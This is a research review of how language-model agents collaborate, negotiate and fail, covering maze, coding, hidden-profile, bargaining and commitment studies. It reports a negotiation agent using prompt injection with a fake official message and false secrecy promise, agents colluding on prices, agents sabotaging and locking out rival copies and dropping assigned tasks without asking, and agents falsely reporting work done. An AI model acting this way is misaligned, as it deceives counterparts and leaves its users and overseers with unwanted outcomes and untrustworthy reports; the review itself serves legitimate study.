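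In one apparent exception, each player had a list of people, and the players had to find the one person on both lists. Scores rose substantially with more turns, but the models were mostly guessing names one at a time. With 16 turns, a program that proposed random names did better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

Eisenstein and colleagues found strong evidence that the models were not giving up what they knew to please their partners. In the chess task, the Gemini models accepted correct suggestions far more often than incorrect ones, although their wording was often full of apologies and agreement. The models' messages also contained more content words than people's messages in a similar photograph task, but people stayed on topic better than most of the models.

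People in that earlier task succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time, more often than any model, and needed only about 60 words between them. The comparison is rough because the people had more photographs to choose from, which made their task harder, but they had no word limit and didn't have to consider that none of the photographs might match.

### Two halves of a map

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, compared how well 32 models solved mazes alone and in pairs. Each member of a pair had a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half of the squares hidden, and together the maps showed everything. The agents had to agree on every step, and the researchers did not tell them how to describe the maze. The score is

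(*a* − *b*)/*a*

where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance still left when the pair stops. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Most models could at least partly solve the mazes alone. The researchers also gave a single agent both half-maps, to account for the difficulty of combining them. Nearly all models still did worse when working with a copy of themselves.

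In one conversation between two copies of the model Grok 3, the agents misunderstood each other's coordinates. The first agent wrote positions as row, then column, without saying so, and the second read them as column, then row. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same in either order, so the agents did not notice the mismatch. When the second agent reported a wall at (1, 2), the first gave up its own correct observation that this square was open. The first had also wrongly described a hidden square, (2, 1), as open, and the two agreed to move there, into the wall.

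The same kind of error occurs when one program reads a price as including tax and another reads it as excluding tax, but here the agents could catch it by talking. Some models did so from the start. OpenAI's o3, for example, began by stating that row 0, column 0 was the top left, listing every square it could see, and asking about particular gaps. GPT-4.1 mini began by describing the squares next to its position and asking what its partner saw. Pairs of o3 scored 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39, although both models could solve the mazes alone.

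The opening message also affected mixed pairs. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first but 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 then copied its partner's looser style and no longer tried to describe the whole map. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the opening message before the weaker model took over. This improved the result substantially, although o3 had seen only half of the map and could not have given away the route. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models helped less the longer the two had been talking.

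### Promises between programmers

Two agents developing software together, like those in the resource game, have to make their separate actions fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on real open-source projects. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's code. A pair succeeded only if their changes could be merged and both features then passed their tests.

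Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features itself. Across all five models tested, pairs did about 30 per cent worse on average than a single agent. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

Unlike in the resource game, talk did not significantly improve success. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents mostly used messages to agree on where each would edit, down to line numbers, but not on what the code should do. One pair kept to separate lines and still failed because the agents had never discussed which values their code should use. In the resource game, agreeing on a few quantities is enough to prevent an overdraw.

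The researchers read 50 of the failed conversations to find the underlying cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan but writes code as though the partner's work will not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises to add a check at lines 100–104 and reports it done, but the check is missing |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

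In about three quarters of these cases, the main problem was that the agents failed to use what they had heard or to do what they had said, rather than a gap in the messages. Similarly, agents in the resource game still broke agreements after the researchers had revealed both sides' projects. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the largest category, because developers teach models to doubt claims they cannot verify. This is sensible with a stranger but unhelpful with a partner whose work the model cannot see. They did not test this hypothesis.

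Cemri et al. (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied a wider range of systems, in which several language-model agents worked together on coding, mathematics and general tasks. According to *ToMAS* (2026), a later benchmark that builds on their work, they annotated 1,642 records from seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. These fall into three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents (failing to track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions), and poor checking of results. Most failures came from how the systems specified and coordinated the work, rather than from weaknesses of the underlying models.

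A catalogue of failures cannot show that any of these behaviours caused a failure, because the same behaviour may be common in successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy, has the same limitation because it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. In the resource game, the judge also labelled good rounds, which allows a comparison. It found mismatched beliefs in 17.1 per cent of the rounds with the best total and 38.8 per cent of those with an overdraw, and broken agreements in 7.4 and 41.7 per cent respectively. Broken agreements are therefore the better sign of an overdraw, while pairs often did well despite a misunderstanding.

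### Facts that only one agent knows

In a *hidden-profile* task, a group has all the facts it needs, but the facts that everyone knows point to the wrong answer. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. Each agent counts three points to one for the first candidate, but the group's combined knowledge favours the second by four to three. Psychologists have used such tasks since the 1980s and have found that human groups spend much more time discussing what everyone knows than what only one member knows.

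Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of this kind in which four copies of the same model discussed two options and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 gave most of their votes to the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A group that voted together on a coin toss would have been right half the time, so the shared facts misled most of the models and discussion did not correct the error.

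Li, Naito and Shirado had earlier introduced HiddenBench, a larger set of 65 such tasks, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). They adapted five of the tasks from experiments in which human groups had reliably failed. *Consilience* (2026) summarises their results for 15 models from four families. Groups often settled on a wrong answer even though they had enough information between them to find the right one. Neither a model's size nor its general reasoning ability reliably predicted how well its groups pooled their information.

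Anthropic, in contrast, reports that more intelligent models performed better. The two findings may be compatible, because Anthropic's models other than Mythos 5 also did badly. The clearest evidence of improvement therefore comes from one recent model, which the earlier study could not have included. Anthropic tested only its own models, and one such result is not enough to tell whether Mythos 5 did better because of its general intelligence or because of something particular to its training.

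### Do more capable models outgrow the problem?

Some of these failures are becoming rarer. Larger models and those that reason step by step usually collaborated better on the mazes, and o3 established a shared description of the map without prompting. Mythos 5 came much closer than its predecessors to pooling all the facts in a group. Many of the poor results come from models that were old by October 2026. Cemri and colleagues' evidence, for example, includes results from GPT-4 and Claude 3, so it is a weak guide to how often today's systems fail.

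Progress on individual tasks doesn't automatically make models better at working together. Grok 3 did worse in paired maze tasks than the smaller Grok 3 mini, which challenged its partners' mistakes instead of deferring to them. In MT-PingEval, newer Gemini Flash models showed much the same pattern as older ones when given more turns. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models would be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy", since capable people also fail in badly designed organisations.

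A model can also improve its results by avoiding the need to coordinate. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed many conflicting changes that they never combined. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and combined most of its changes. Judged only by how often their edits conflicted, all three newer models would have looked like good collaborators.

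How often agents disagree, and about what, may change as models improve. Davidson and colleagues found that strong and medium-strength models disagreed with their partners more often than weak ones did. Disputes about facts, such as whether a square was open, were most common among medium-strength models, while strong models argued more about strategy and how to describe the maze. Some disagreement is useful, because an agent has to notice a misunderstanding before it can repair it. But agents can't settle a dispute over strategy by checking their maps.

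Trust is also a difficulty. In another of Anthropic's tests, four scouts reported on conditions that a listener couldn't see, and one of them sometimes lied. Newer models were better at discounting the liar's reports. A hidden-profile group, however, must believe a single member whose information contradicts what everyone else thinks. Making a model more sceptical in general would help it discount the liar but make it worse at the group task, so an agent has to learn whom to believe and when.

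Capability helped most in tests where all the agents shared a goal and the same answer was right for everyone. The resource game adds a conflict over who gets what, but it was not tested with a flagship model. When Anthropic gave agents incompatible instructions in a separate experiment, its strongest models often locked the others out before making peace.

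## How do deals and disputes between language-model agents turn out?

Pairs in the resource game often did well despite a misunderstanding, so people who have an agent negotiate for them can't judge it by its number of communication errors alone. They also need to know how often it makes a deal, how much of the gain it gets for them, and whether they would want what it agreed to.

### A tournament of written instructions

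In February 2025, a competition run from MIT produced 180,098 negotiations between agents. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025; final version in PNAS, 2026) modelled it on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which experts submitted strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for their agents in ordinary language, tested them, and revised them. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences between models could not explain why one agent beat another.

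In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three exercises. In one, they haggled over the price of a chair. In the other two, they negotiated a rental contract and an employment contract, each covering several issues that the two sides valued differently, so both could gain by trading concessions. If the agents failed to agree on the chair, each scored zero, which represented buying or selling elsewhere. If they failed to agree on a contract, each got 500 points out of a possible 3,500.

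GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance, which an agent could combine. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant being forceful and pressing one's own interests.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, warmer agents earned more for themselves in every kind of exercise. In the contract negotiations, they also created more value for the two sides together. But among contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned slightly fewer points than colder ones and had no advantage in joint value. They did better overall because they reached deals more often.

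An agent that earns less per deal can still earn more overall if it closes more deals. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 per cent of its contracts at an average of 1,800 points, and a cold one closes 60 per cent at 2,100. If each agent receives 500 points when a negotiation fails, the warm agent averages 1,670 points per negotiation and the cold one 1,460.

Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often. In price negotiations, they still did better on average. Their conversations were also longer, and long conversations were strongly associated with failure.

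MIT Sloan (2026) describes a competing agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose designer told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it made so few deals that it struggled to claim value. Some of these walkouts may have been bargaining failures, since an agent concerned only with its own score should have stayed whenever the terms were better than its alternative. Others may have been sensible refusals of terms that were worse than no deal.

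A warm agent could still bargain hard. The designer of one such agent, "Therapist 2.0", told it to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned by listening "to get every drop of value" from the deal. It was effective at both reaching deals and claiming value.

The link between warmth and success may not be entirely causal, because participants chose their own style, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it (quoted in Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). The agents also met only for one-off negotiations, so the competition can't show whether a friendly manner or a hard bargain works better when the same two agents meet again.

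Language models often misstate their price limits when the other side can't check them. One competitor's agent, "Inject+Voss", used *prompt injection* to learn its counterpart's real limit, which means it planted text that a model mistakes for an instruction it should follow. It sent a message that looked like an official instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers, from the first to the last it would make, and falsely promising that nobody would see the answer. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left on its counterparts.

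Agents could also win points without taking advantage of the other side. The agent that earned the most in the contracts first privately worked out its goals, how much each issue mattered, and when it would walk away. Its counterparts were more satisfied than those of all but one other agent. However, language models supplied these satisfaction ratings, and in a separate check their ratings correlated only 0.58 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

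### People, language models and statistical agents

An impasse in the competition ended the negotiation, but *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which a player could try again after a refusal. Three players each began with 10 chips of every colour. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had a private value for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. The players took turns proposing a swap, with nine proposals in all. If both of the others accepted, one of them, picked at random, made the trade.

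The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games in groups of three and could keep some of their winnings. The researchers gave the same starting positions to groups of language-model agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to groups of Bayesian agents programmed for this game.

The researchers compared each group's total gain with the highest total that would leave no player worse off than at the start. The Bayesian agents reached between 74 and 80 per cent of that maximum, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people reached 59 per cent and the language models up to 62 per cent. GPT-4o did about as well as people, while Gemini did worse. The maximum is a demanding standard because finding the best set of trades would require knowing every player's private values.

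The Bayesian agents achieved the highest gains even though the other players often rejected their proposals. Suppose a player values blue chips at $0.20 each and offers five of them for eight green ones. The proposer would gain $3.00, and a partner who valued blue at $0.90 would gain $0.50. A partner who valued blue at $0.70 would refuse, but would have given five green chips for the five blue ones. If both partners refuse, the proposer has used one of its three turns but has learned that neither values blue above $0.80. A Bayesian agent uses this information to choose its next offer.

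GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left its partners a substantial share of the gain, and they usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but their partners rejected more of them. Despite these differences, groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents created similar total value.

A high acceptance rate can mean that an agent gives too much away. The danger is greatest against a partner that asks for more, but Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player, so they didn't test how much GPT-4o would concede to a Bayesian agent. Both language models date from 2024. The researchers also tried two later models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

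### What a stronger model is worth

In December 2025, Anthropic held a week-long market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each of them a budget of $100. Its language model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then advertised and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees again.

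According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. The agents had listed more than 500 items, many of which didn't sell, but an unsold item is a bargaining failure only if somebody would have paid enough for it. Participants' fairness ratings for the deals were close to 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Of those asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

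Anthropic had secretly run four versions of the market in parallel. In two, including the one that counted, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the models were assigned at random, comparing them gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing warm and cold instructions.

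People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable because the median price was $12. Opus sold a laboratory-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and came down to $35.

These gaps shift money between owners without destroying value. The missed deals could be more serious, but some of the goods Haiku agents missed may have gone to faster or more persuasive Opus agents.

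The participants hardly noticed any of this. They gave deals by Opus agents an average fairness score of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Their satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

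Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may not realise they are losing out. A seller who receives $35 for a ruby has no obvious way to tell that another agent would have got $65. But the participants saw the results of all four markets before they ranked them, so some may have noticed the lower prices and cared more about which goods they got. A split of 17 to 11 could also easily arise by chance.

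*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports similar evidence from a study by Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and others, in which agents bargained for both consumers and merchants in simulated shopping. Buyers with the weaker agent tended to pay about 2 per cent more than if the agents had been evenly matched, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14 per cent of their profit.

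The second figure sounds much worse because the two percentages have different bases. If a shop buys a phone for $900 and sells it for $1,000, its profit is $100. Cutting the price by $14 lowers it by only 1.4 per cent but reduces the shop's profit by 14 per cent. A small difference in bargaining skill can therefore matter a great deal to a business with thin margins, especially if it sells thousands of phones.

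In Project Deal, using a better model helped more than telling the agent to be tough. Some participants asked for aggressive bargaining and others for a friendly approach. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. After accounting for that, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either.

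This seems to conflict with the MIT results, where manner mattered. The difference may be that agents in the competition negotiated in pairs and failed if they didn't agree, while an agent in Anthropic's market could turn to another buyer or seller. The market, with only 69 participants, could also have been too small to show a modest effect.

### Deals that the owner might not want

One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Nothing suggests that the two agents misunderstood each other about the board or its price. If this was a failure, it was probably between the owner and his agent. The short interview may not have established that he had a snowboard, and the agent could not check with him before buying. Dafoe and colleagues would call that a problem of alignment. The purchase could also be considered a kind of success, since Claude had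 worked out his taste very accurately from little information.

Another agent made up a detail without doing any obvious harm. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, it wrote that it had just moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person chatting online. The outing still took place, and the false detail didn't change what anyone did, so it was not miscommunication in the sense used here.

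The shopping study contains a clearer failure. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost about $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought it. If the phone was worth only $500 to the buyer, the deal left them $400 worse off than buying nothing. One example doesn't show how often agents overspend, but Stanford HAI reports that they didn't always respect their users' constraints.

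A study that measured only how often agents agree would count this purchase as a success. But an agent that turns down a bad deal can be more useful to the person it buys for than one that always reaches an agreement.

Agents can also collude against customers. In another of its experiments, Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

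The competition, the chip game and Project Deal did not test whether agents would keep a deal they could profit from breaking. Deals in the competition and the chip game took effect as soon as the agents agreed. In Project Deal, Anthropic had promised that the exchanges would take place, and the traders were colleagues selling each other goods for about $20 on average, so they had little reason to take the money and keep the goods. In the resource game, agents could break their agreements and sometimes did.

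### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents got in one another's way without having agreed to negotiate. The experiment was based on behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use. It asked three copies of the same model to rewrite the same piece of software, assigned each a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. Whenever one agent put its version in place, it displaced another's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time.

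Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Repeatedly losing work is some evidence of this, but it would also happen if somebody had given another agent a conflicting instruction, a possibility the agents mostly failed to consider at first. They sabotaged one another's work, sometimes in disguise, and protected their own. Their suspicion resembles Abbaschian's attributional distortion, although it began before they had exchanged any messages to misread.

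Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Truce | All three agents agreed on a way to end the dispute, for example by standing down |
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Withdrawal | All but one of the agents refused to take any further part |
| No settlement | The dispute was still going on when the time ran out |

With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens of disputes went unresolved with each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

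The share of truces makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some of its runs one agent won by force before it reversed what it had done and made peace with the other two. Good intentions and technical skill didn't always go together, and a more capable agent could shut the others out sooner. One copy of Mythos Preview considered this and noted in its reasoning that shutting them out might harm "real colleagues", but it weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the software unusable.

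Many of the truces came after an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims, and left a note explaining its own task. In many of these runs the agents also apologised, removed the harmful programs they had installed, and asked for a person to decide. This suggests that one message at the start might have prevented much of the damage, but the experiment can't show how much because it had no comparison in which the agents knew about one another from the beginning. Agents that are willing to explain themselves may also be more willing to make peace for other reasons.

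Even when the agents understood the problem, they could not satisfy all three instructions, because the software could end up in only one language. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled this with a contest over which version performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, suggested a contest it expected to win. It also looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept, much like in the earlier disputes over welfare functions. The agents using the other two languages lost and conceded gracefully.

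The contest ended the fight, but it also led two agents to abandon their assigned tasks without asking anybody. A developer who needed the software in one of the losing languages would not have considered that a good settlement. Agents that stopped and asked a person to decide gave up some independence but left the choice to somebody who could find out why the instructions conflicted.

All three sides in Anthropic's experiment also used the same model. An agent may find the wording and reasoning of an explanation easy to accept when it comes from a copy of itself. An agent from a rival company might send the same explanation insincerely, or might be trying to stop the work. The suspicion that did so much harm in the experiment would then be correct.

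## What reduces these failures, and what does each remedy cost?

A remedy has to fit the cause of the failure. Clearer messages don't remove a conflict of interest. When three agents were rewriting the same software, a note explaining each agent's task might have prevented much of the sabotage, but the software could still only have ended up in one language. And a binding contract can't help two programs that interpret its terms differently.

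### Checking what a message means

When a message is unclear, a language model may invent the missing details instead of asking for them. In an example from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one agent tells another to "set the counter", and the second may pick the wrong counter or the wrong value.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes that firms whose agents deal with one another agree in advance on what important terms such as "delivery" or "authorise payment" mean. It also proposes that the platform the agents share enforce a common message format. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that a format can't settle what a field such as "deadline" means. Agreed definitions help to settle such meanings, but they take time to negotiate.

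These are proposals, but two experiments described earlier are relevant to them. In the maze task, pairs of weak models did better when a stronger model wrote the opening message. In the resource game, showing both agents all the projects almost eliminated mismatched beliefs but hardly reduced broken agreements.

Reading terms back can catch differences nobody anticipated if the receiver uses its own words. If the buyer's program offers 68 for the printing press and the seller's program replies "68 confirmed", both programs treat the price as agreed, but the seller still adds tax. "You will pay 68 in total, of which 11.33 is tax" would expose the mistake.

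*What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes a way to force agents to respond to one another. Every answer must contain a part that checks the other agents' answers and a part that refers to them explicitly. Software searches for the labels "Verification:" and "Reference:" and, if either is missing, prompts the agent again, up to three times. The software checks only for the labels, so an agent can fill in both parts and still have misunderstood the other answers.

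*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measured how clarification affected agents that operate a computer for a user. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Original instruction | Clarified beforehand | Retry after a pass-or-fail signal | Retry after specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
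| Kimi | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Clarification beforehand helped all three models, but specific feedback on a failed attempt helped more, because some ambiguities appear only once the agent starts work. Part of that gain comes simply from having a second try. The feedback also came from a cooperative simulated user that had seen the failed attempt. By contrast, a seller's program may not clear up a confusion that favours its owner, and a second try is expensive once the press is on a lorry.

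A clear message also has to arrive before the receiver acts. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studied Claude Opus 4.8 agents as they edited the same software. Their messages were mostly to the point, but recipients read about two thirds of them, and little more than a fifth before making their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. The agents looked for messages mainly at the start and end of a turn, so requiring them to check before each edit might help, though it would add some waiting. This rule would not be enough on its own, because some pairs agreed on a design and then both edited the same function.

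A written record of commitments addresses that second problem. In the resource game, an agent agreed to buy 8 wood and then ordered 10. Software that compared each order with the recorded agreement could have blocked the larger order, although neither study tested such a check.

A record can also help after a deal goes wrong, but it won't settle what a disputed term meant, because each firm can point to the same entry and claim that its agent acted correctly. Reid and colleagues recommend that contracts name an arbitrator and allow a period for cancelling high-value deals. But these procedures work at human speed, and the agents may make many more deals on the same misreading before anyone rules on the first. Abbaschian argues that people survive constant misunderstandings because they can correct them with little effort, almost automatically. He sees a general trend in which AI intermediaries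 are removing those corrections faster than anyone is building substitutes.

### Promises that take effect together

If both sides understand a deal but gain by breaking it, they need a way to bind themselves. Programs that can read each other's code can do this, but firms may not want to reveal their code. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, designed a procedure that doesn't require it. Each round has three stages:

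1. Each agent proposes an action of its own.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone commits, the agents carry out the plan. If anyone declines, they all choose freely.

In the sale of the press, the seller's program would propose to ship and the buyer's program would propose to pay. Neither is bound unless both commit, in which case each side gains 15. If the buyer's program proposes to keep the money, the seller's program can decline and keep the press. Never making a deal is also an equilibrium, so the agents still have to discover that they gain by committing.

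Each agent uses reinforcement learning to learn separate policies for what to propose, when to commit, and how to act without a deal. In Zhu and colleagues' method, *differentiable commitment learning*, an agent estimates how a small change in its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, and how that would change its own payoff. It can base these estimates on the others' actual policies or on its own approximations of them. Simpler methods treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. An optional penalty during training discourages plans that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no deal.

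In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it with a probability close to 1. When they had no joint commitment, they learned always to betray. Agents that trained independently and agents that could offer each other payments also ended up betraying each other.

A harder test used a repeated game where one agent gets 2 and the other loses 1 if they choose different actions, and both get 0 if they choose the same one. No single-round deal gives both agents more than 0. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 a round. The method also worked with up to ten agents in a game about contributing to a shared fund. With the optional penalty, the agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99 per cent of the time.

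The agents played small games and learned alongside one another, so the results don't show whether agents from different firms would propose compatible plans. The procedure makes a deal safe to accept without determining which deal to choose. Taking turns was an obvious compromise because the game treated both agents alike. But in the concert game, where Bach gives the players 4 and 1 and Stravinsky gives them 2 each, they could keep declining each other's plans.

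### Enforcement and mediators

In the experiments, the simulated environment enforced every plan that all the agents had accepted. Firms would need another way to enforce their agreements. In the press sale, each side could leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if caught cheating. The seller can gain 50 by keeping the press, and the buyer can gain 65 by keeping the money, so the seller's deposit must exceed 50 and the buyer's must exceed 65. If the third party catches only half of all cheats, the deposits must exceed 100 and 130 respectively, although the deal earns each side just 15.

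Reid and colleagues suggest *smart contracts*, programs on a shared ledger that release payments automatically when set conditions are met. A smart contract can hold the buyer's money without either side needing to trust the other. But it can't check whether a press has arrived, so both sides have to trust whoever reports the delivery. Reputation is cheaper and can deter an agent that will need partners again. But it works only if an agent can't come back under a new name, and even then an agent can build up trust over many small deals and cheat on a large one.

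A mediator goes further by recommending a deal or acting for the agents that accept its help. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with a mediator trained to maximise the agents' total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that mediator came second. Another version of the mediator, which had to give each agent a reason to follow it, did not settle on either cooperation or betrayal, possibly because it estimated the agents' payoffs inaccurately.

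The parties have to trust a mediator's impartiality, discretion and idea of fairness. A mediator that maximises the total payoff would send the concert-goers to Bach every time, and the second player might reasonably object. If the two sides disagree about welfare functions, they will disagree about which mediator to appoint for the same reason. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that even an honest mediator cannot bring about every worthwhile sale when the price limits are private. Verified claims and conditional disclosure address the problem of private information more directly.

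### Letting the clash happen in a safer form

Two parties that can bind themselves may be able to make a clash less harmful even if they can't agree on a split or on what would happen without an agreement. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduce the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Aliceland's choices are in the rows and its payoff comes first.

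| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a negotiator. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so the negotiators consider only the four outcomes at the top left. If both demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3. The parliaments don't know how likely this is.

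The parliaments can still do better by giving both negotiators new instructions. Neither negotiator may raise an army, and each must treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The negotiators now face the same four pairs of numbers as before, so if they would have clashed with armies, they should clash without them. But an unarmed clash is really worth 1 to each country, and every other outcome is worth the same as the one it replaces.

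This reasoning assumes that the negotiators never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options. The parliaments don't have to predict whether either negotiator is aggressive. If both would always have made a demand, each country's payoff rises from −3 to 1. If each would have made a demand a quarter of the time, which is one equilibrium of the game, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

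Having the negotiators treat a harmless clash as worth −3 preserves each side's bargaining position. If they knew it was worth 1, both would do best to make a demand every time, and each country would always get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert, for a payoff of 2, would then be worse off under the change and might refuse it.

That is also a practical weakness, because each country must believe that the other's negotiator will act as though the clash were costly. Each must also trust the other not to arm, since an unarmed country that faces an army gets −5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) constructs safe Pareto improvements from promises whose breach the other side can detect afterwards, such as a promise to disarm. This requires less than reading each other's code, but the parties still need a way to deter or punish a breach.

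One party can sometimes limit the damage by acting alone. Suppose an extortionist threatens to wreck the press unless its owner pays. The owner could build an agent with a *surrogate goal*, such as protecting a cheap poster, and have it respond to threats against the poster exactly as it would to threats against the press. The extortionist is then just as likely to be paid if it threatens the poster instead, and the owner loses only the poster if the threat is carried out. The extortionist has no reason to switch targets unless it finds the surrogate goal credible. If it ignores the poster, the owner is no worse off than before, provided that the agent still responds to threats against the press in the same way. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes methods for giving language-model agents such goals.

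*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids the artificial payoff by letting the players change the real outcomes. Both first play a symbolic game, for instance by writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper. A binding contract then translates the pair of words into actions and payments. The paper's example is a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never concede, because swerving always gives it more.

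| Words chosen | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

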